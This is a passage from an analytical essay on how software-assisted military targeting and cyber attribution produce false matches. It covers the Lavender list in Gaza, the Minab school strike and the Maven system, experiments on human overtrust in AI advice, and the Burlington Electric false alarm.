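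The rating is a similarity score, like the scores in a face search. But a face search compares two photographs to judge whether they show the same person, while Lavender, as the officers described it, rated how closely a person's behavior resembled a militant's. A police officer or a militant's cousin may have the same contacts and habits as a militant, so the system could detect a real resemblance and still misidentify the person.

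The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The number depended on the threshold, and when commanders defined a militant more broadly, the list also included police and civil defence workers. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

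An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Those 3,700 would be only 0.16% of the other people in Gaza, so the system could also be described as wrong about fewer than one innocent person in 600. London's police report false alerts in a similar way, as a share of all the faces scanned.

The real number of errors could have been much higher, because staff checked a sample at only one threshold, and lowering the threshold adds people who resemble militants less. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, including 2,000 errors, and half of the next 17,000 names were wrong. The full list of 37,000 would then contain 10,500 errors, or 28%.

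The 90% figure also depends on what counted as a correct identification. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample defined "militant" equally broadly, they would have counted a ministry clerk as a correct identification.

### Twenty seconds for each name

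One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The main check was reportedly whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

Checking that the target is a man would catch very few mistakes. If all militants are men, and 90% of the people wrongly marked are also men, the check lowers a 10% error rate only to about 9%. The officer would have needed evidence that distinguishes militants from men who resemble them, and 20 seconds is not long enough to find much of it.

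Even a correct rating could lead to the wrong person's death. The officers said the army tracked marked people through their phones and often bombed them at home. If a man had given his phone to his brother, the army might kill the brother instead, along with anyone else in the house.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

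A week later, The Guardian reported on a recording that is hard to reconcile with the first part of this denial. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the head of data science and AI in the signals intelligence unit described a tool that started with known militants, ranked other people by how similar they were to those militants, and applied a threshold. He said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. But he also said that people made the decisions, which agrees with the military's account.

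Both sides could be right about the review, because an army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Similarly, Jacksonville Beach's written policy treated face search results as leads, but an officer there still obtained an arrest warrant with little more than a search result and a lineup.

The six officers had direct experience and some described their own conduct unfavourably, which makes their account more credible. But each saw only part of the operation, and the 20-second figure is one man's estimate of how long he spent on each review. Nobody outside the military has published an inspection of Lavender, its list or the review records, so the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate are also unverified. The public does not know how many marked people the army attacked, or how many of those it had marked by mistake.

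### The Iranian school on a list of naval targets

American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry.

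Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) also gives at least 157 killed, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Military Times attributes a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives 175 or more.

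American intelligence had classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. That was once reasonable, since satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2016, a barrier separated them and the school had its own entrance.

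Later changes made the building's purpose easier to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017 and that new walls separated a medical clinic from the other buildings in 2022. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school also had a website and used social media.

Some of these signs were ambiguous on their own, since soldiers also play football and a military base may have internal walls. The play markings were harder to explain on a naval base, and anyone who looked for the website could have settled the question.

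### The note that never reached the target database

One American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to MIDB, the main database for developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late.

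Anyone who opened the official record therefore saw the old classification and no sign that a colleague had questioned it. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. A letter published by Senator Kaine's office complains that the military kept "revalidating" the school as a legitimate target.

The repeated reviews could make the record look stronger than it was. A reviewer who confirms only that the database still lists a naval facility adds no evidence that the facility is still there, just as the San Francisco dispatcher who looked up Denise Green's misread plate number added no evidence that the number had been read correctly.

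The age of the satellite images probably doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the barrier had been standing for about three years, and the pitch and painted walls had appeared in an image from the year before. If the date is right, someone either missed these signs or did not think they were important.

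A change in military priorities may also have contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which manages the target database, had traditionally paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. When the Trump administration made the navy a leading target, planners needed records that analysts previously had little reason to keep up to date.

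### Choosing a thousand targets for the first day

CENTCOM, which ran the attack, entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets. Maven is a Palantir product that combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and drone video, and helps staff choose targets and plan attacks. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times says Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, while The New York Times says Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest. None of these accounts shows that Claude classified the school as a military site, and that classification was already years old when Maven received it.

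American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. If they had three days, one team working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each target, and ten teams would have had about 43 minutes.

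The short schedule is only a partial excuse, because the school was a fixed building. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts could have corrected its record at any time in the previous ten years.

Officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Commanders who could not check every record could have postponed attacks on the sites with the oldest records, especially sites that posed no immediate danger.

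Several checks could have exposed the mistake:

| Check | What it could have shown | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target | That the classification was out of date | Unclear |
| Computer comparison of old and new satellite images | New walls, the entrance and the play area | Unclear |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | That children might be present | No |
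| Legal review | Whether the target was lawful, if the file was accurate | Reportedly yes |

A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip target vetting on the first day of a campaign. But if vetting did take place at Minab, it failed, so the official's view offers little reassurance about the process. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will assess it as one, however carefully he applies the law.

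CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing such harm. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the military chose not to involve the team in planning. The team's reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review might not have caught the error, but the specialists would at least have studied who lived and worked nearby rather than just checking whether the database listed a base.

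### Human error or too much trust in Maven?

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists. They argued that artificial intelligence probably would not have made this error, since it can compare many images and search public information quickly. A Ukrainian drone maker interviewed by Military Times also thought the error was in the coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

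They have a strong case that the error began with people, since a person created the classification and others failed to change it. The argument that AI would have avoided the error is weaker, because the military was already using an AI system, which did not prevent the strike. A program can find a school's website only if someone has designed or instructed it to look for it.

Officials from the inquiry later described a larger role for the software. They told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Their mistake resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed problems that their automated aid did not flag.

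A missing warning is evidence that a record is current only if the system checks for outdated records. Staff who did not know whether the system could detect them would see the same screen either way, as with the Gettysburg's faulty IFF equipment.

Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They also said that military users often develop their own understanding of what such tools do, which may differ from what the contract says.

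Palantir may be right about the contract, but that does not settle whether the company or the military should have corrected the users' expectations. Former senior officers work for Palantir, and some have high-level security clearances at CENTCOM's headquarters. They may have been able to learn how staff were using the system, though there is no public evidence that they knew about this misunderstanding.

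After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies, which supports the claim that software can help with this kind of error. The addition also suggests that Maven lacked such a function when the staff were relying on it.

Stale records and excessive trust in Maven could therefore both be part of the explanation. Woodcock and Dorsey call it a "narrow question" whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. Even if none did, software can help an old mistake reach a commander faster and with fewer people examining it.

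### How an old label differs from a fresh match

The Minab school's classification was a database label, a stored statement about what a place or person is. The record's coordinates matched the building, but its description was out of date. A fresh match starts from a new observation, and it goes wrong when the operator attaches the wrong record to that observation, as in Robert Dillon's case.

False matches and outdated labels therefore need different checks. A better algorithm or a higher threshold can prevent some false matches but can't correct an outdated label, which requires a new observation of the site. If analysts had compared a recent satellite image with the one used for the original classification, the differences would have given them a reason to investigate.

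A label also becomes less reliable as it ages. The real rate at which military sites change use is unknown, but if it were 1% a year, a ten-year-old label would have about a 10% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A list of 1,000 such labels would contain about 96 mistakes. Most of the mislabeled sites would probably be empty buildings or warehouses, not schools, but an attack on many old targets can include serious errors even when each label looks reliable.

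Old and recent intelligence can look identical by the time it reaches an operator. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told Democracy Now! to imagine a map of white dots, each with details such as what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. One dot might represent last night's drone footage and another a classification from 2013. Unless the operator can see where each description came from and when somebody last looked at the site, he has no reason to trust one less than the other.

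A date can also mislead if it records the last review rather than the last observation. A file marked "reviewed in 2025" may describe a building that nobody has examined since 2013. At Minab, confidence in the classification reportedly stayed high as the target passed from analysts to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Each could take the others' agreement as support, although they may all have been relying on the same record.

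Lavender's list, as the officers described it, would have hidden uncertainty in a similar way. A name just above the threshold would appear on the same list as one far above it, so the officer who approved the attack would not see which match was strong and which was weak.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by September 2026, although officials said it had been almost complete for months. Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, but an official told CNN that it needed more time to examine mistakes going back years. In October, Delo's *Objava politično občutljivega poročila o napadu na šolo šele po volitvah*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had postponed publication until after the November congressional elections. The report was still unpublished in late November, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarises an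 Atlantic article.

Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. This delay affects the evidence as well as accountability, because nearly everything known about the note, the staff's expectations of Maven and the schedule comes from unnamed officials, who may prefer explanations that protect their own organisations. Published findings could show which images planners used, whether anyone carried out target vetting and what Maven displayed.

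Secrecy may also have kept the lessons from people who needed them. CNN's sources said CENTCOM restricted information from the inquiry to a few officers while commanders were still attacking Iran. By early July, the military had also not ordered a broader intelligence review of the strike. One source said that review could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry. That is a reasonable explanation for postponing the review, but it does not explain why other planners could not be warned about old labels.

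In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

### Earlier uses of Maven in Syria and Somalia

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Pentagon data published in 2024 indicated that it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30%. These figures cover new matches and do not measure the risk of a mistake like Minab, where the error was in the record.

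Correctly recognising an object does not establish that it is a threat. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the people who interpreted Maven's correct detection of a vehicle were wrong about who was in it.

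Shabibi (2026) tells this story in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He also examines Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. He finds that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived and that there is no evidence it made strikes safer or more accurate.

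The increase does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, because the rules for strikes had changed nine months earlier. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), the military then no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically".

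The number of strikes rose before Maven arrived. SpaceWar reported that Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018.

| Period | Strikes | Strikes per month | Was Maven in Somalia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2017 | 34 | 3.8 | Only from December |
| 2018 | 47 | 3.9 | Yes |
| January and February 2019 | 24 | 12 | Yes |

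The monthly rate hardly changed in Maven's first year and then tripled in early 2019. Maven might have helped the military find more targets by then, or commanders might have ordered more attacks for other reasons. More strikes would usually kill more civilians even if accuracy stayed the same, so deaths per strike would be a better measure than total deaths.

Even that measure would be hard to interpret. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, so one strike that killed ten people could change a whole year's figure. The two sides also disagree about who was a civilian. For years, the US military maintained that it had killed no civilians and said that the armed group al-Shabaab had an interest in making false claims.

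The military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so researchers cannot compare them with strikes that did not. Shabibi's analysis is therefore stronger as a rebuttal to the claim that Maven reduced civilian deaths than as evidence that Maven increased them.

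## Experiments on threat judgements made with AI advice

The public record on Gaza and Iran cannot show how often officers accept wrong recommendations from software. Researchers have studied the question with simulations instead, in which a participant classifies a target as friend or enemy, sees a machine's advice, and can then change their answer.

### Why researchers ask for an answer first

Final answers alone don't show whether a person followed the machine's advice, because she may have thought the same thing already. Suppose a participant's final answers match the machine's in 80 of 100 rounds, and she never abandons an answer that the machine supports. If her first answers matched in 60 rounds, she switched to the machine's answer in 20 of the 40 rounds in which they disagreed. If her first answers matched in 78, she switched in only 2 of 22.

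First answers also help to show whether changing was wise. Suppose an operator working alone classifies 70 of 100 aircraft correctly, a machine classifies 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right at first | 63 | 7 |
| Operator wrong at first | 27 | 3 |

An operator who always defers to the AI corrects 27 mistakes but makes 7 new ones, which would be cases of automation bias. An operator who never defers avoids those 7 but leaves the 27 uncorrected. The 27 may be cases of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either error can kill people on the operator's own side, because the operator may accept wrong advice that a friendly aircraft is hostile or reject correct advice that it is friendly.

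A drawback of this design is that people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the computer's classification before they had formed a view. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that, in face matching, deciding first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. These experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly a machine influences someone who sees its answer first.

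### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone missions in which the AI advice was worthless. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A tick marked places occupied by enemies, and a tilde marked those occupied by civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried.

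Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take it seriously. In each of the 12 rounds, the participant answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then a robot gave its opinion. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but participants did not find out during the task which answers were right.

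| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed with the person. *Study*, a press release from Holbrook's university, UC Merced, reports that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%, without that qualification. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy over all rounds of the first experiment would have been about 63%.

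The robot's agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points in both experiments, although the agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right (a likelihood ratio of 1). People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost 8 or 9 points. Those who changed their answer had been less confident to begin with. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 before the change and 48 afterwards, so they followed the robot without becoming convinced that it was right.

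Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which fairly describes the outcome, but the participants' reasoning was not absurd. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. If the robot had been right 80% of the time and the participant 70%, the robot would have been right in 63% of their disagreements, and changing the answer would have been sensible. The number of disagreements was not much of a warning either, because at those accuracies the two would disagree in six or more of 12 rounds about 28% of the time. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent when they had seen no evidence of it.

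The robot's human appearance explains little of the effect. A physical robot was no more persuasive than a projected one. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

The task tested people's memory for symbols, not their ability to recognise a threat. Holbrook and colleagues say it was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. People who had first answered "civilians" were also less likely to change their minds than people who had answered "enemies", so persuading people to attack was harder than persuading them not to.

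### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see every feature clearly.

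In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, so it is not comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' 58%. Random advice disagrees about half of the time, so people probably changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

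Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance that a person would change their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more understand its limits.

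The fall from 25% to 16% does not by itself show better judgement, because a stubborn person would also change fewer answers. For more direct evidence, an appendix by Horowitz and Kahn looks at people who had done badly during practice, and at the changes they made that either corrected a mistake or spoiled a right answer. The share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

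The top of the curve is also based on data from few people. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 people got both knowledge questions fully right.

A more basic problem is that participants did little better than chance at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so many of the changed answers are weak evidence of whether people would abandon a judgement they had good reason to trust. People who were better at the task relied less on the algorithm. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers after 18% of its recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

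Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the algorithm's advice more often than the human's.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Military training could increase or reduce automation bias. Officers under pressure to act quickly might hand decisions to software, particularly if they do not understand its technical limits. But they also study military technology and have a strong personal interest in using it properly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested these opposing hypotheses on cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Their third hypothesis was that cadets would reject good advice less often than the public, because cadets are trained to work with such systems.

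In May 2025, 236 cadets did the same aircraft task for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covered only advice from the algorithm and only the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

The public switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These rounds include those in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%. On both measures, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make this mistake, which supports the more optimistic of the two hypotheses.

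The reason for the difference is much less certain. Defense One (2026) wrote that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work", but the experiment had no group of cadets without that teaching. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely explanation but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and a person who knows the answer has less reason to accept a wrong one. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and their sample included countries other than the United States. The adjusted comparison accounted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

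That comparison also weakens one version of the training explanation, which is that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Cadets scored far higher than the public on background in AI, but background did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, the statistical model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey.

Cadets paid attention to how reliable an adviser was said to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, although in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

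### When people refuse good advice

Kahn and colleagues found almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in the public (45.1%) and cadets (44.4%). They concluded that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from accepting bad advice had not protected them from rejecting good advice.

These rates are probably far too high. The researchers counted an unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, and they appear to have included people whose first answer was already correct. The public sample should have produced about 1,580 easier rounds with advice from the algorithm (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%), and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include every such round, even those where the participant's first answer matched the advice. A participant who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from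 the algorithm and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

The mistake could hide a real difference between the groups. Cadets were probably right more often at first, so more of their unchanged answers would have been harmless agreement and fewer true rejections. The third hypothesis may therefore be correct. Kahn and colleagues do warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

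*Black Box Warfare* (2026) offers better evidence that military personnel can be wary of software. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

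This result seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But comparing two sources shows only which one people prefer, and they could still trust both too much. For example, an officer could approve 95% of human recommendations and 85% of a machine's when only half of each deserved approval. Approving fewer strikes is also a mistake only if the rejected strikes were justified. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

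The Israeli and drone experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were civilians who doubted their own memory, had to choose between two answers, and never saw the robot make a mistake. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes earlier research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err, but became less averse when they had some control over the result. The review also notes that non-experts can give algorithms a lot of weight.

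People's own accounts of how much they trust a machine can also mislead. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in war, participants often said that they distrusted a computer's moral judgement, and none reported following it blindly. But people persuaded by a machine may still explain the decision with reasons of their own, so an answer recorded before they see the advice is better evidence.

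Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis had identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its output. The crew did act against Aegis's data, but the Navy's investigation did not find that they rejected the data because it came from a machine.

### Tests of possible remedies

In the Israeli experiments, giving people more information about the reasons for a recommendation removed the gap in approval between human and machine recommendations, and the abstract reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. However, equal approval does not show that people approved the right recommendations, because an explanation that makes an officer more willing to accept a good recommendation could do the same for a bad one.

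*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested a similar remedy where the right answer was known. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from software that was right 75% of the time. They used its advice more accurately when they could see how it made its calculations, but not when they could see its confidence level. The task was closer to planning than to identifying an enemy, so the benefit may not carry over.

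Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, describe mixed results from attempts to reduce overreliance on AI advice. Some attempts increased it by implying that the software suited the operator's task better than it did. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see advice, or showing advice only on request. An earlier study found that such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task, but the drone experiments did not include them.

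### What a simulation can establish

Random assignment makes these experiments good at isolating causes. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments had no relevant information, so the quality of its advice cannot explain why participants changed their answers. The experiments are much less useful for estimating how often operators make the same mistakes at work.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that paid online participants may make little effort and may not represent the people who would use a system. The cadets and the Israeli personnel are closer to real users, but neither group was making real life-or-death decisions. Real consequences could make people more careful, or more anxious to share responsibility with a machine.

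*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Participants relied on automatic cues to a fairly reasonable degree, whether tired or alert. The cues did not improve their detection when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's confidence may be an especially poor guide to whether a threat is real.

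Simulated advice is also wrong far more often than a usable system's would be. The robot and the aircraft adviser were wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system give 1,000 correct answers may be less prepared for a wrong one than any of these participants were.

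Command pressure is harder to reproduce in an experiment. An officer may distrust software and still approve its targets quickly because a commander wants a certain number by morning. This would reconcile the Israeli experiments with the account of the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than the individual's bias. They suggest testing this with teams instead of people working alone.

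The aircraft experiments also could not measure omission errors, such as relying on Maven to flag old intelligence about the school in Minab, because participants could reconsider only when an adviser gave an opinion.

A test that offers one recommendation at a time also cannot show what the system has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software discards the alternatives and presents a single best target, so the commander cannot compare them. To measure the effect of this omission, researchers would need to give some participants the full list of possible targets and others only the system's choice, then see whether the two groups picked the same target.

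## Two false matches in the attribution of cyber attacks

Attributing a cyber attack means identifying who carried it out. Analysts compare the traces it left with traces of earlier attacks, much as police compare a face with stored photographs. But an attacker can choose much of what his software looks like, which a thief can't easily do with his face. A wrong attribution can lead a government to blame or punish a country that did nothing.

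In both cases below, the computers found a real match, but it did not show who was responsible. A laptop in Vermont had contacted an address on a list of Russian hackers' addresses, and a program that attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics contained the same data as North Korean software.

### What an indicator of compromise shows

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) defines an indicator of compromise as an observable trace of an attacker or their activities. It may be a network address, a fragment of code, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Security staff load lists of indicators into a scanner, which reports any match with the traffic or files on their network.

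| Matching trace | What the match shows | How someone else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Two connections used the same computer or network | They used the same public service, or the address changed hands |
| File hash | Two files are identical | Two attackers obtained the same program |
| Code fragment | Two programs share some code | Both programmers copied a public source |
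| Method of attack | Two attacks worked in a similar way | One attacker learned from the other |

An indicator can therefore identify a file very precisely but reveal little about the person who used it. Analysts get closer to a name by combining many indicators with knowledge of the attackers' habits and usual victims. Paine and colleagues say that an indicator is not much use unless the recipient knows which attacker it relates to, what part it played in the attack and when it was last seen in use. They also recommend removing old indicators, because an address that an attacker has abandoned may now belong to somebody harmless.

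Defenders can often act without knowing who is behind an attack. Blocking a suspicious address takes little effort and works equally well whether the attacker is a spy or a petty criminal. An indicator can be good enough to justify blocking an address but far too weak to support an accusation.

### One laptop at Burlington Electric

On 29 December 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report on Grizzly Steppe, their name for the Russian hacking operation that had broken into the Democratic Party's computers. They attached a list of 876 internet addresses and warned that some traffic from these addresses might be legitimate.

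Burlington Electric, a utility owned by the city of Burlington, Vermont, loaded the indicators into its scanning system. When an employee went to check his Yahoo email the next morning, the system reported that his laptop had contacted a listed address. In *Hear the 'Hacked' Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words* (Hackett, 2017), general manager Neale Lunderville explains that staff disconnected the laptop and told the federal authorities. The laptop was not connected to the systems that control the electricity grid.

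That evening *The Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US grid through a utility in Vermont. It relied on unnamed officials, some of whom had said that the hackers' code was inside the utility's system, according to its later account, *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Each retelling made the claim stronger, as in the FBI's summaries of its meeting with the Spanish police. A connection to an address was reported first as Russian code and then as an intrusion into the national grid.

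The utility added to the confusion because its first public statement also said that it had "detected the malware" on a laptop. It changed this to suspicious internet traffic only over the weekend. But it made clear from the start that the laptop was not part of the grid, which anyone could have learned by asking beforehand.

The utility and the *Post* disagree about whether the newspaper asked before publishing. Lunderville said the *Post* first contacted the utility ten minutes after publishing. A *Post* executive said reporters had tried to reach both of Vermont's main utilities, and quoted a sentence from what she called the first version of the article. An archived copy of the first version does not contain that sentence, according to Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017). Within about two hours of publication,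 Vermont's governor and one of its senators had publicly condemned the hack.

The *Post* corrected the claim about the grid the same night, but its editor's note still described the laptop as "hacked", as The Hill's *Washington Post corrects story on Vermont utility breach* shows. Three days after the original article, the *Post* reported that investigators were finding evidence that Russia had not attacked the utility. They had seen traffic involving the same address elsewhere in the country, and it may have been harmless.

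Investigators also found that the laptop contained Neutrino, a set of tools criminals commonly use to deliver malicious software. It did not appear to be linked to Grizzly Steppe. Disconnecting the laptop was therefore a good decision, even though the match that prompted it was poor evidence of Russian involvement.

### Why shared addresses cause false alarms

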